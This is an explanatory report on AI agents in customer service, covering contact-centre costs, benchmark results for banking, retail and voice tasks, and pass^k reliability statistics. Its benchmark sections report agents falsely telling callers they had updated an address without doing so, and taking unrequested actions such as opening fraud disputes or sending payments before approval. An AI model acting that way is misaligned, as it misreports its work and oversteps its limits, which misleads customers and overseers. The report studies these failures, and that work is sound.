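# AI agents in customer service: how reliable they are and what replacing human staff costs

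## How customer service works and where an AI agent fits

An AI agent in customer service is software that talks with a company's customers and can act on their accounts. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce language in response to its input. The agent is connected to the company's systems, so it can look up an order, issue a refund or block a bank card during the conversation. Companies use these agents to take enquiries that would otherwise go to human customer service representatives.

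Estimates of how widely AI agents are used depend on what is counted. Salesforce, which sells AI agents, surveyed 3,075 service professionals in March and April 2026 and reported that 66% of customer service organisations used them, up from 39% in 2025. An organisation counts even if it has only one small deployment, and some of the agents only sort incoming cases and don't talk to customers. Counting conversations gives a lower figure. In ContactBabel's *The 2026 US Contact Center Decision-Makers’ Guide* (2026), based on a survey of 207 US organisations, 18% of web chats ran without a representative, up from 6% in 2020. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, found that customers' use of company chatbots was statistically unchanged since 2022.

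### The contact centre

A contact centre is the department that answers a company's customers, and a contact is one enquiry from start to finish. According to ContactBabel's *The 2025 US Contact Center Decision-Makers’ Guide* (2025), calls to a representative made up 62.2% of inbound contacts, email 18.6%, automated phone services 8.9% and web chat 7.9%. Most contacts still come by phone, so an AI agent that works only in chat reaches a small share of them.

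Managers watch handling time, the minutes a contact takes up. The average service call lasted 423 seconds in 2024, about seven minutes, up from 306 seconds in 2012, probably because simple questions have moved to websites and apps, leaving representatives with the long ones. After the call, the representative still has notes to write and forms to fill in, which the trade calls wrap-up. According to ContactBabel, representatives spend 49.6% of their paid time talking, 13.7% on wrap-up and 12.2% waiting for the next call. Email, chat, paperwork and training take up most of the rest. The waiting is hard to remove because calls come at irregular times, and a centre that kept everybody busy every minute would have very long queues.

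Customers care most about getting their problem solved. When asked for their top three priorities, 63% included having it solved the first time and 49% included a short wait. Customers whose problem isn't solved tend to get in touch again, often through a more expensive channel. A quarter of callers in ContactBabel's 2026 edition had already tried and failed to solve their problem online.

Many companies pass some of this work to an outsourcer, a firm that runs customer service for others, often from a lower-wage country. Teleperformance and Concentrix are among the largest. According to Bordeaux's *Sierra*, an April 2026 profile of an AI agent vendor written for the research arm of the investment firm Contrary, 55% of companies outsource some customer care.

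### Why labour is most of the cost

Bordeaux estimates that labour makes up 60% to 80% of a contact centre's operating costs. Every call occupies a person for its whole length, so the cost per call stays about the same as the number of calls grows.

Seven minutes of talk (423 seconds) costs about $2.50 in wages at $21.53 an hour, the 2025 median pay given in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives*. Talk fills only half the paid hour, so the wage cost of a call is nearer $5. Benefits, supervisors, recruitment, premises and software add to that, and ContactBabel's 2026 average for an inbound call is $7.20. ContactBabel also found that a call costs 47% more than an email and 23% more than a web chat, which implies roughly $4.90 per email and $5.85 per chat. Bordeaux's range of $10 to $20 a call is well above this, but ContactBabel's figure is the safer guide because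 it comes from a survey of the centres themselves.

Turnover adds to the cost of human staff. ContactBabel put annual turnover at 30% in 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 289,500 openings a year among 2.67 million customer service representatives, all to replace people who leave. Recruits usually train for two to four weeks, but training in finance can last several months, which the employer pays for before the recruit has taken many calls.

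### Phone menus, AI agents and assist tools

Contact centres used automation long before language models. In ContactBabel's 2025 guide, 77% of centres used touchtone menus, in which a caller might press 1 for balances and 2 for lost cards. People write every branch of these menus in advance, so a menu cannot give a caller a made-up refund rule, but it also cannot help a caller whose problem fits none of the options. Older chatbots work in much the same way, with typed keywords instead of buttons.

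An AI agent accepts any request in the customer's own words, and it writes a new reply and chooses its next step each time. This lets it handle requests that nobody foresaw, but it also means nobody can list in advance everything it might say or do.

An assist tool uses similar models but leaves a representative in charge. Sierra, the vendor that Bordeaux profiles, sells one that listens to the conversation, suggests next steps and drafts replies for the representative to send. The representative can catch a bad suggestion, but the company still pays for their time. Only 5% of the centres ContactBabel surveyed had this kind of help during calls, though another 81% planned to have it within two years.

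### One contact, step by step

Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, built a test around a fictional bank, Rho-Bank, and published the full sequence of correct actions for some of the customer contacts. In one, a simulated customer, Yuki Nakamura, played by a language model, asks to close her Platinum Rewards card because the annual fee is too high.

Before the conversation starts, the model receives instructions that describe its job and the company's policy, meaning the written rules on what it may do for a customer and in what order. The model takes these instructions into account in each reply, but nothing forces it to follow them. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) argue in *PolicyGuard* that instructions alone are not enough. The failures they describe are mostly skipped steps, such as issuing a refund without checking the customer's identity or making a booking the customer never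 explicitly confirmed. About two thirds of the requirements in the airline policy they studied concern steps like these.

**Search.** A bank's rules are too long to include in full in an agent's instructions. Rho-Bank has 698 documents, so the agent must query a search tool and work from the results. For Nakamura, it needs the bank's protocol for customers who want to close a card. Search can miss the right document or rank it low in the results. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 309 queries to a live customer service system. The right help article was among the first 50 results for 96.76% of them, but in first place for only 56.31%. Replacing the language model changed the accuracy of the final choice by less than one percentage point, so a better model would not have solved the problem. An agent can also search for the wrong thing. When a Rho-Bank customer asked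 which account paid the highest referral bonus, many agents assumed that she meant credit cards. Shi and colleagues attribute about 23% of failures to poor searching and assumptions of this kind.

**Identity check.** The agent asks Nakamura for details such as her date of birth and address, compares them with the bank's records and logs the result before it does anything with the account. ContactBabel estimates that US contact centres spend $12.3 billion a year on doing this by hand. The records can be incomplete. In a case from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the customer's email and billing address matched, but the phone field in the database was empty. The policy required only two matches, so the agent could continue. An agent that accepts less than the policy requires may give an impostor access to the account.

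A **tool call** is a request the agent sends to a company system, naming an operation and the details it needs, to get information or change a record. For Nakamura, the agent must check for open disputes and for replacement cards still in the post. It then finds that she owes $75 and, with her consent, pays it from her checking account. Next it must check whether the bank tried to keep her as a customer in the past year, and log her reason for leaving. She has held the card for three years, and the protocol offers a one-year fee waiver to anyone with at least two. She does not know about the waiver and will not ask for it. If the agent closed the card without these checks and the waiver offer, it would do what she asked but break the bank's procedure.

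An agent must also do things in the right order. Another Rho-Bank customer wants to dispute a payment and raise her credit limit, but the bank automatically rejects an increase while a dispute is pending. Many agents handled the requests in the order she made them, starting with the dispute. Doing things in the wrong order accounted for about 5% of failures. In about another 4%, the agent took the customer's word for something it could have looked up, such as a claim that the bank had already approved her disputes. A third customer has lost her wallet and asks the bank to freeze her card, but the rules for that card require cancellation. Errors at this step are more costly than others because a tool call can move money.

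The model writes its reply from all the information it has been given, including material the customer should never see. In the data leakage case, the customer's record carried a "critical" internal risk level and a watchlist flag. Both ruled out a refund, but the policy barred the agent from mentioning either, so it had to refuse without giving the real reason. The model can also invent details, such as a fee or a deadline that no document supports.

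**Closure or escalation.** Nakamura accepts the waiver and the contact ends. If the agent had been unable to help, it should have escalated the contact by passing her to a representative. Sierra's agent, as Bordeaux describes it, gathers the key details and writes a summary for the representative, so the customer does not have to start again. Wu and colleagues' system has three options at each turn: answer, ask a clarifying question, or hand over. Ordinary program code, outside the model's control, limits how often the system may ask and enforces the rules on handing over. Reviewers judged 89.52% of a sample of its live sessions correct, against 79.00% for the older system that only searched and answered.

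If an AI agent escalates too rarely, customers who need a person can't reach one. In a Gartner (2026) survey of 3,566 customers, 87% called it essential that companies using AI agents offer a way to reach a person. If the agent escalates too often, the company pays for both the software and a representative to handle the same request.

### Resolution, containment and wrong closure

A resolution is a contact in which the customer's problem was in fact solved, correctly and within policy. Nakamura's fee waiver is one.

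Containment means only that the contact ended without the customer reaching a representative. If a customer asks a bank's AI agent about a missing transfer, cannot find the reference number it asks for, and gives up, the contact counts as contained even though her money is still missing.

A wrong closure is a contact that the agent marks as solved although the outcome was wrong or against policy. For example, a customer reports a card payment he does not recognise. The agent tells him to contact the shop and marks the matter as solved, although the bank's policy is to open a dispute. The customer may never learn that he had a claim, and so never complain, and a containment report would count the contact as a success.

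Vendors can count a conversation as resolved even when the customer's problem wasn't. Intercom, which sells an AI agent called Fin, counts a resolution when the customer confirms that the answer helped, and also when the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help. According to its help page, this includes frustrated customers who just leave, unless Fin detects the frustration and escalates. Intercom removes the resolution from its count if the customer returns to the same conversation, but phoning the next day doesn't meet that condition.

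One company checked its own figures and posted the result on Intercom's user forum under the title *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*. Over four weeks, Fin took part in 40 conversations, and the software marked 16 of them (40%) as resolved. The company read those 16 and found that Fin had not solved 9, which leaves 7 of 40, or 17.5%. The sample is tiny and comes from an annoyed customer, but any buyer can check its own resolved conversations the same way.

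### An invented bank

The worked examples from here on use an imaginary bank, with figures chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The bank receives 100,000 contacts a month. Half are easy, such as checking a balance or activating a new card, and each takes 6 minutes of a representative's paid time. The other half are hard, such as disputed payments, and each takes 12 minutes. A paid hour costs the bank $40, including wages and overheads.

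| | Contacts a month | Minutes each | Cost each | Hours a month | Cost a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50,000 | 6 | $4 | 5,000 | $200,000 |
| Hard | 50,000 | 12 | $8 | 10,000 | $400,000 |
| All | 100,000 | 9 on average | $6 on average | 15,000 | $600,000 |

The bank's average of $6 is plausible, since it falls between ContactBabel's figures of $7.20 for a phone call and about $4.90 for an email. Easy contacts make up half of the bank's volume but only a third of its hours. An AI agent that resolved all of them without escalation would therefore handle 5,000 of the 15,000 hours of work. The other 10,000 hours go to the contacts with the longest procedures.

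## Testing an AI agent on simulated customers

A company can test an AI agent on simulated customers, each played by a second language model, before the agent talks to real ones. The agent gets the company's policy and a copy of its systems, and the two models hold a full conversation. The best-known public tests of this kind are the τ-bench (tau-bench) family, which researchers at Sierra, the vendor that Bordeaux profiled, started in 2024. Sierra has an interest in how people judge AI agents, but it publishes the tasks and the code, and other organisations run the tests themselves.

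### How a τ-bench task works

In one task from the retail part of the test, a customer of an online shop wants to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct an address. The task begins with a fresh copy of the shop's database of invented customers, orders and products. The agent receives a policy document with the shop's rules and a set of tools for reading and changing the database. It cannot see the simulated customer's instructions, which contain the two requests and the details needed to pass the identity check. The customer reveals these during the conversation, much as a real one would. A language model writes the customer's replies to the agent, so the conversation goes somewhat differently each time.

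When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. If the agent ordered the wrong puzzle, failed to update the address or changed a record it had no reason to touch, it fails the whole task. Some tasks also require the agent to tell the customer a particular fact. The agent gets no partial credit and no credit for politeness. The main score, pass^1, is the share of tasks that an agent solves on a single attempt.

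The first version covered a shop and an airline. In June 2025 Sierra released τ²-bench, which added technical support for a phone company. In these support tests the customer also has tools, so the agent must sometimes talk the customer through a step that only the customer can carry out. In March 2026 Sierra announced a third version (*τ³-Bench*, 2026), which added a bank and spoken calls and corrected faulty tasks in the older parts.

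### Retail, airline and telecom scores

Scores on the original tasks have risen a lot. In the 2024 paper that introduced τ-bench, Yao, Shinn, Razavi and Narasimhan reported that their best agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, solved about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. In May 2026, Shi and colleagues wrote that leading models routinely scored above 80% on the retail, airline and telecom tasks.

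Results from outside groups are roughly similar. Princeton University's HAL project, which tests agents independently, leaves out 24 of the original 50 airline tasks because its *Benchmark* page lists them as faulty. The agent ranked first in Princeton HAL's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* solved 83.1% of the remaining tasks. In June 2026, the highest telecom score on LLM Reference's *tau-bench* page, which collects published results, was 95.3%.

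These high scores come from tests that give the agent the complete policy at the start. The policy for a small invented shop fits into an agent's instructions, but a bank's rules fill hundreds of documents. This difference matters a lot for Kolibri-1, a model from the German company Aleph Alpha, which solved 94.7% of telecom tasks, 76.7% of airline tasks and 69.9% of retail tasks, but only 38.1% of banking tasks.

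### τ-Banking

The τ-Banking tasks are the closest in the family to the regulated work of a real bank. They take place at Rho-Bank, the fictional bank where Yuki Nakamura tried to close her card. Its 698 documents total about 195,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, or very roughly 150,000 English words. Some describe products, including details such as the fees and interest on a savings account, and others are internal procedures for staff.

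Shi and colleagues built this library with language models and then corrected it by hand. They started with a structured table of products and their features, so that they could check each fact, and had the models turn it into overlapping articles like those a company accumulates. They then wrote 97 tasks, adding or changing documents where a task needed it. Two reviewers who had not written the tasks checked that each had a correct answer and that the listed documents were enough to reach it.

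On average, a task requires 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents, and the longest task requires 33 calls. The agent starts with 14 tools, and another 51 are named only in the documents. To open an account, for example, the agent must find the article that names the right tool, unlock the tool and then call it. Tool names end in arbitrary digits, so an agent cannot guess them and cannot do the work without finding the right document.

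For example, according to Sierra, an agent handling a disputed payment may have to find the right dispute policy and work out whether the customer should get a provisional credit, money the bank pays out while it investigates. It must then freeze the card, open the dispute and issue the credit, in that order.

The simulated customers follow scripts with conditions. In one script, the customer waits until the agent has frozen all three of her debit cards, then mentions that one of them has turned up in a jacket pocket. Conditions like this let the researchers steer a conversation towards awkward cases. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), a program alone grades all but one of the 97 tasks, with no language model as judge.

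### A task in which two policies collide

Jordan Chen, a simulated customer, is a marketing consultant who has just formed a company. Chen asks the agent to close a Bronze savings account, open a business checking account, close an Evergreen checking account and open a new personal savings account, in that order.

An agent that handles the requests in that order cannot complete them all. Rho-Bank will not open a business checking account for a customer who has any account marked as closed, so closing the Bronze account first blocks the second request. The bank also requires an existing account at least 14 days old before it opens a new savings account. Chen's only other account is 12 days old, so closing Evergreen blocks the fourth request. Both rules concern opening accounts and are in separate documents, so an agent that looked up only the closure procedure before starting would find them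 too late.

In the correct sequence, the agent first checks Chen's identity and looks at all of Chen's accounts. It then opens the business account and the new savings account while both old accounts are still open. Next it moves $150 out of the Bronze account and closes it, then moves $3,500 out of the Evergreen account and closes that.

Chen makes this harder by objecting. The script has Chen ask why the closures can't come first, since it seems more logical to clean up before adding anything, and the agent must explain the rules instead of giving way. The agent must also choose the right accounts for Chen, who wants a business account with no monthly fee or minimum balance, and a savings account that allows 10 to 15 withdrawals a month, compounds interest daily and refunds cash machine fees. The agent fails the task if it chooses anything other than the Navy Blue and Silver Plus accounts.

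### What the first models scored

The best agent in March 2026 ran on GPT-5.2, set to reason at length before answering. It solved 25.5% of the tasks on a single attempt and 9.3% in every one of four attempts. Shi and colleagues varied what the agents could read to find out whether the agents failed at searching or at using what they found.

| What the agent could read | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
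|---|---|---|
| No documents | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| All 698 documents at once | 11.9% | Too long for the model |
| Top results of a keyword search | 24.5% | 17.8% |
| Top results of a search by meaning | 24.7% | 19.6% |
| Files that the agent opened and searched itself | 25.5% | 24.7% |
| Only the documents the task required | 32.7% | 39.7% |

The last row matters most to a company planning to buy a better search system. Even when given exactly the right documents, the best model failed about 60% of the tasks. Better search would have raised Claude's score by 15 points at most and GPT-5.2's by about 7. The other failures came from misreading the rules, combining them wrongly or not carrying them out. With the whole library pasted into its instructions, GPT-5.2 scored less than half of what it did by searching, probably because the relevant rules were lost among hundreds of irrelevant ones.

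Besides searching poorly, doing things in the wrong order and taking the customer's word, agents often failed to account for how products affect one another, which caused about 14.5% of failures. One customer wanted the highest possible interest rate on savings and was willing to open other products to get it. Many agents recommended a savings account whose rate rises when the customer also holds a particular credit card, even though a different savings account paid more without any card.

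Some of the better scores also came with long waits. GPT-5.2, when it searched the files itself, took a median of 187 seconds to reply to each customer message and averaged 26 minutes per task. Claude Opus 4.5 scored less than one point lower and took 21 seconds per reply and about 3 minutes per task. These timings depend partly on how fast each provider's servers were running. Still, few customers in a chat window would wait three minutes for every answer, so a company should check an agent's response times as well as its score.

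### Newer banking scores

In May 2026 Shi and colleagues published results for 11 newer model variants. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting did best, scoring 37.4%. Some of the gain over March may come from the test setup, since each agent had only one way of searching in March but could choose among keyword search, search by meaning and direct access to the files in May.

The newest scores come from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs public tests on AI models. On 1 December 2026, its *τ³-Banking Benchmark* listed Qwen3.8 Max from China's Alibaba first with 51.3%, followed by xAI's Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. Artificial Analysis uses a different setup from Sierra's, so the difference between 37.4% and 51.3% does not measure progress since May. The order of the top three also means little, because less than one percentage point separates them and each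 of the 97 tasks counts for about one point.

The best model on either list still fails about half of these tasks or more. If the imaginary bank's 50,000 hard contacts a month were as difficult as τ-Banking's tasks, an agent scoring 51.3% would get about 25,650 right and 24,350 wrong. Real contacts are probably easier on average, because Shi and colleagues designed their tasks around awkward cases. The difference depends on the bank's rules and customers, so the bank would have to write test tasks from its own contacts to measure it.

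### What strong agents do differently

Shi and colleagues also compared thousands of recorded conversations to see how strong agents behaved. The weakest agents searched once, at the start, and relied on those results, while strong agents searched again whenever the customer brought up something new. For example, if a customer mentions halfway through that the matter is a medical emergency, the bank may have a special procedure that the opening request would not have suggested. GPT-5.5 also searched for the right escalation procedure when a customer grew frustrated, whereas weaker models continued with their original plan.

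GPT-5.5 solved more tasks than GPT-5.2 with fewer searches, 9.1 per task against 19.4. Its queries described the situation precisely, for instance by combining the words for a transfer, a frustrated customer and a medical emergency, so its first search tended to find the right internal document. Older models tried one loosely related query after another until they found something useful.

The remaining difference is whether an agent stops when the work is done. Many models completed every required action and then did something the customer had not asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute when she wanted only a replacement card. In the test, the extra record makes the final database wrong, so the agent fails the task. At a real bank, the dispute would open an investigation into a payment the customer may have made herself. Claude Opus 4.7 did this less than Claude Opus 4.6.

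A company choosing or setting up an agent can look for the same behaviour in its own test conversations. This evidence is weaker than the scores because it comes from reading the records, not from an experiment that changed one habit at a time.

### How phone agents are built

Chat scores don't cover phone calls, which make up most of a contact centre's work. The older of the two ways to build a phone agent chains three programs: a speech recogniser turns the caller's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. The company can use any text model and keeps a written record of what the model received, but if the recogniser mishears a word, the model receives the wrong word as if the caller had said it.

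The newer design is an audio-native (or speech-to-speech) model, which takes in and produces sound without a transcript in between. OpenAI, Google and xAI all sell one. These models can listen while they speak, so a caller can interrupt them. As of May 2026, Sierra had not published a direct comparison of the two designs.

A phone agent has far less time to reply than a chat agent. Callers expect an answer in about a second, and the audio-native models in Sierra's tests took 0.9 to 1.15 seconds to react. In the banking tests, Claude Opus 4.5 took 21 seconds per reply.

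### τ-Voice

In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a text agent's ability remains on the phone. They took 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks from the existing tests, kept the same policies, tools and databases, and replaced the typed conversation with a phone call. A language model writes the caller's lines, with hesitations such as "um", and a speech synthesiser speaks them in one of seven voices. The software reduces the audio to phone-line quality and adds background noise and short dropouts. Every two seconds, it decides whether the caller should interrupt.

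Each agent took the calls under two conditions. In the clean condition, the callers had American accents, stayed quiet while the agent spoke and called from silent rooms. In the realistic condition, they had varied accents, called from noisy places, interrupted the agent, coughed and spoke to other people in the room.

GPT-5, a text model that reasons before it answers, solved 85% of the same tasks in writing. In clean audio, xAI's voice model solved 51%, OpenAI's 49% and Google's 31%. In realistic audio, they solved 38%, 35% and 26%. Most of the drop from GPT-5's score was therefore already present in clean audio. GPT-4.1, a text model that does not reason at length first, solved 54%, close to the best voice models in clean audio. This suggests that a lack of thinking time explains much of the gap between GPT-5 and the voice models.

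The researchers then took the retail tasks and added one difficulty at a time.

| Retail calls | OpenAI | Google | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audio | 71% | 45% | 48% | 55% |
| With noise | 67% | 40% | 46% | 51% |
| With varied accents | 60% | 44% | 30% | 44% |
| With interruptions and asides | 57% | 33% | 52% | 47% |
| Everything together | 45% | 30% | 39% | 38% |

Noise did the least harm. Accents lowered scores by 10 points on average, but the effect varied widely between models. xAI's score fell by 18 points and Google's by one. An agent with this weakness would give worse service to customers with some accents, and the difference would not be visible in a single average score. Ray and colleagues treat the accent results as indicative only, because the accents came from a speech synthesiser. It makes sense for a buyer to test with recordings of its own callers and report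 the results for each accent separately.

The jigsaw puzzle task is an example of what goes wrong in conversation. Google's voice model took the call, with street noise in the background. After eight seconds, the agent talked over the caller's opening sentence. A minute later, when the caller cut in to answer its question about which problem to deal with first, the agent stayed silent for five seconds. Then the caller said "give me a moment" to someone else in the room, and the agent broke off its question to reply.

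The three models each had this problem in a different form. OpenAI's model answered almost everything it heard, and ignored coughs and remarks to other people only 6% of the time. xAI's interrupted the caller nearly once per turn. Google's failed to respond to almost a third of the caller's turns.

### Misheard names at the identity check

Two people went through 91 failed calls and marked the first serious mistake in each. They attributed 77 to the agent and 14 to the simulated caller. Of the agent's mistakes, 29 were reasoning errors and 26 were mishearings. In another 12, the agent made something up, such as telling the caller "I've updated your shipping address" without having sent any tool call.

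Calls broke down most often at the identity check. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when the caller spelled them out letter by letter. Because the agent may not open the caller's account until the check succeeds, one wrong letter blocks the rest of the call. Some agents went silent after several failed checks. The problem particularly affects banks, where almost every contact begins with an identity check. Callers can type an account number on the phone's keypad, but a keypad is little help with a name or an email address.

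Word error rate, the usual measure of speech recognition, can miss this weakness. It is the share of words that a recogniser gets wrong, and it counts a mistake in "the" as heavily as a mistake in a surname. FLybot1050, Zhong and Bezzam (2026), in *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*, scored recognisers on 300 recordings of people at work that contained 1,482 exact values, such as phone numbers and file paths. OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 and NVIDIA's Parakeet both had a word error rate near 10%, but Whisper preserved 87.31% of the exact values, losing about one in eight, while Parakeet preserved 78.81%. A company choosing a recogniser should therefore check how often it gets names and reference numbers right.

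### Later gains, and tone of voice

Voice models have improved quickly since the first tests. Sierra's *τ-voice* (2026) reports that the best score in realistic audio rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. The last 29 points of that gain took about two months and came from an xAI model, grok-voice-think-fast-1.0, that reasons before it speaks. It solved about 79% as many tasks as the best text models, while the figure for voice models earlier in the year was about 45%.

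τ-Voice scores what the agent does with the caller's words, and a caller's tone can matter as much. Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou tested this in June 2026 with four voice systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, according to Language Log's *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay*. In their scenarios the words and the voice pointed in different directions. All four systems acted on the words. They approved wire transfers that callers authorised in frightened voices, ended calls with crying callers who insisted that nothing was wrong, and enrolled people whose agreement was plainly sarcastic.

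The wire transfers are the worrying case for a bank. Fraudsters often stay on the line and coach their victim through a payment, and a representative who hears fear in the caller's voice can stop and ask questions. An agent that processes only the caller's words would send the money once the victim answered its security questions correctly.

### Right result, wrong procedure

Comparing databases also misses anything that isn't recorded in them. τ-Banking partly gets around this because Rho-Bank's procedures tell the agent to record steps such as the identity check and the customer's reason for leaving, so a skipped step leaves a gap in the records. But many steps in a regulated contact leave no such record. For example, a representative may have to read out a warning, or ask for consent before an action rather than after it.

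*CXBench* (2026) tested seven models on 120 tasks in six fields, grading both the outcome and the procedure. In banking, 94% of the 140 runs reached the right outcome, but only 6% also followed the required procedure. A bank that checked only outcomes would have thought the agents were almost ready for use. The gap was smaller in the other fields, but at most about 26% of runs in any field passed on both outcome and procedure.

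*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) found similar problems in a test of four models on 50 banking tasks, in which simulated employees supplied information and approved actions. Across 1,600 attempts, agents often reached the right decision but carried it out wrongly. They charged fees twice, split a correct total wrongly among the recipients, and sent payments while approval was still pending.

Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026), in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, built a test with stricter grading for customer-record work, such as updating bookings, orders and loyalty accounts. The three work at Salesforce, which sells customer-record software. Each of the 555 tasks has its own list of checks, which can cover the tool calls and their order, the reply, the final records and things the agent must never do. The agent must meet every check to pass the task.

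In one example, a customer checked out for $15.50. The agent replied correctly and made the expected calls in the right order, but it also put the purchase through twice. Only the check on the final records caught this, which showed a loyalty balance of 310 points instead of 155. Across all the systems, 650 runs passed the check on the reply but failed the task as a whole, about a tenth of the runs that had such a check.

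The sixteen systems in the test solved between 64.3% and 83.6% of the tasks, with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scoring highest. Customer support was the hardest of the nine business areas. The systems solved an average of 56.4% of the support tasks, about 21 percentage points below their average on travel, the next hardest area. Overall rank was a poor guide to performance on support tasks. Muse Glimmer 30B did best on them, solving 68%, but ranked twelfth overall.

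An agent can obey the rules and still fail to complete the customer's task. On tasks with explicit prohibitions, the systems avoided the forbidden actions in 91.2% of runs but finished the whole task correctly in only 66.8%. On tasks without prohibitions, they finished correctly in 82.1% of runs.

### Complaints

A complaint may have no single correct final state in the company's database. The company has to find out what happened, decide what it owes the customer and leave the customer feeling fairly treated. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, October 2026) tests this with 2,500 scenarios built from public complaints that customers sent to airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops and delivery companies on X. The simulated customer knows the full story, while the agent starts with only the company's records and an opening complaint. The customer reveals more,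 accepts an offer or walks away, depending on how the agent responds. Another language model then scores each conversation from 1 to 5 on how the agent treated the customer, how it handled the process and how fitting the outcome was.

The best two models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, averaged between 3.4 and 3.8 in every industry. Weaker models lost many customers. With GPT-4o mini, between a third and nearly half of the customers walked away, compared with 1% to 5% with GPT-5. Most of the models tested are well behind the current best, so the scores are probably out of date.

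The agents tended to offer compensation instead of asking questions to understand the complaint, and they did much better when the researchers gave them the full story at the start. Offering more compensation did not lead to higher scores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored slightly higher than GPT-5 while offering 15% less, and Qwen3-32B offered the most of any model but scored lower than both.

Written guidance on how to handle a complaint considerably raised average scores, from 3.45 to 3.92 for GPT-5 and from 3.50 to 3.90 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while the amounts the models offered fell slightly. Adding example cases to the guidance removed most of the gain in scores, so each addition to an agent's instructions is worth testing separately.

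## Measuring whether it succeeds every time

An AI agent that solves a task once may fail it on the next attempt, because a language model generates its words partly at random and customers put the same request in different ways. A bank may get the same request from hundreds of customers a month. If the agent refunds a wrongly charged fee for three customers and refuses two others in the same position, its single-attempt success rate, pass^1, is 60%. An agent that always got three kinds of request right and always failed on two others would have the same pass^1, but the bank would find it much easier to manage.

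### pass^k and its estimator

The 2024 paper that introduced τ-bench also introduced a stricter score, pass^k, which is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task. If the agent's chance of solving a task is p, its pass^k on that task is p^k, and the score for a whole test is the average over the tasks.

Nobody can observe p directly, so a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate of pass^k for that task is

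C(c,k) / C(n,k)

where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The bottom line counts every group of k attempts that the tester could pick, and the top line counts the groups that contain only successes. Suppose an agent solves a task in 4 of 5 attempts. There are 10 ways to pick two of the five attempts, and 6 of those pairs are both successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. If c is smaller than k, the estimate is zero. If n equals k, the test's score is simply the share of tasks that the agent solved every time.

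Squaring an observed success rate of 4 in 5 gives 64%, which is too high an estimate of the chance that an agent succeeds twice in a row. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains that squaring the rate pairs some attempts with themselves, and an attempt always has the same result as itself. The error can be large when there are few attempts. For example, an agent with an even chance of solving a task has a 6.25% chance of solving it four times in a row (its true pass^4), but a tester who made four attempts and raised the observed success rate to the fourth power would get 16.6% on average.

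Some tests report a similar-looking score, pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits a programmer who can discard failed attempts, but it is of little use in customer service, where an agent can't discard an attempt that sent a refund to the wrong account.

The choice of measure can change which model looks best. Artificial Analysis runs each of the 80 tasks in its data-analysis test five times and ranks models by pass^5. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra takes the top three places at different reasoning settings, with scores from 61.3% to 62.5%. On a single attempt, the best model is Inkling 2 Small with 71.3%, and on pass@5 it is Inkling 2 Mini with 91.3%.

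### Two agents that both average 80%

Two agents can have the same pass^1 of 80% but different pass^4 scores. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time on every task, its pass^4 is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. If it always succeeds on 80% of tasks and never on the rest, its pass^4 is still 80%.

Suppose the predictable agent fails on every request that involves a joint account. The bank can send joint-account customers to representatives, and the agent will then get everything it handles right. The erratic agent will fail on a fifth of its remaining contacts, whichever ones the bank takes away. The only way to catch its failures is to have somebody check every contact, which uses up much of the time the agent was meant to save.

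Sending difficult contacts to people also depends on recognising them early. If the agent fails on joint accounts, the bank can identify those contacts as soon as the agent opens the customer's record, but it cannot identify customers who change their minds halfway through until the conversation is already under way.

For a given pass^1, a real agent's pass^k falls between two limits. The lower limit is pass^1 raised to the power k, reached when every task is equally hard for the agent. The upper limit is pass^1 itself, reached when the agent always or never solves each task. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves the lower limit. It models an agent's run as a Markov chain, a series of steps in which the chance of each next step depends only on the current one. If the runs share some condition, such as the difficulty of the task or the wording of the instructions, pass^k is at least as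 high as it would be if the runs were fully independent. The gap between the two values therefore measures how much success depends on the shared condition.

### Where the failures fall in τ-Banking

In March 2026, GPT-5.2 scored 25.5% on τ-Banking when it opened the bank's files itself. Its pass^4, the share of tasks it solved in all four attempts, was 9.3%. If all 97 tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass^4 would have been only 0.4%. GPT-5.5 scored 37.4% and had a pass^4 of 20.6%, compared with the 2.0% expected if all tasks had been equally hard for it. Both agents therefore failed much more often on some tasks than on others.

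Shi and colleagues published every score from pass^1 to pass^4, which is enough to calculate how many tasks each agent solved in none, some or all of its four attempts.

| Tasks solved in | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, opening files itself | 59 | 5 | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| Expected if all tasks were equally hard for it | 30 | 41 | 21 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2, searching by meaning | 57 | 14 | 9 | 4 | 13 |
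| Claude Opus 4.5, given the right documents | 43 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 26 |

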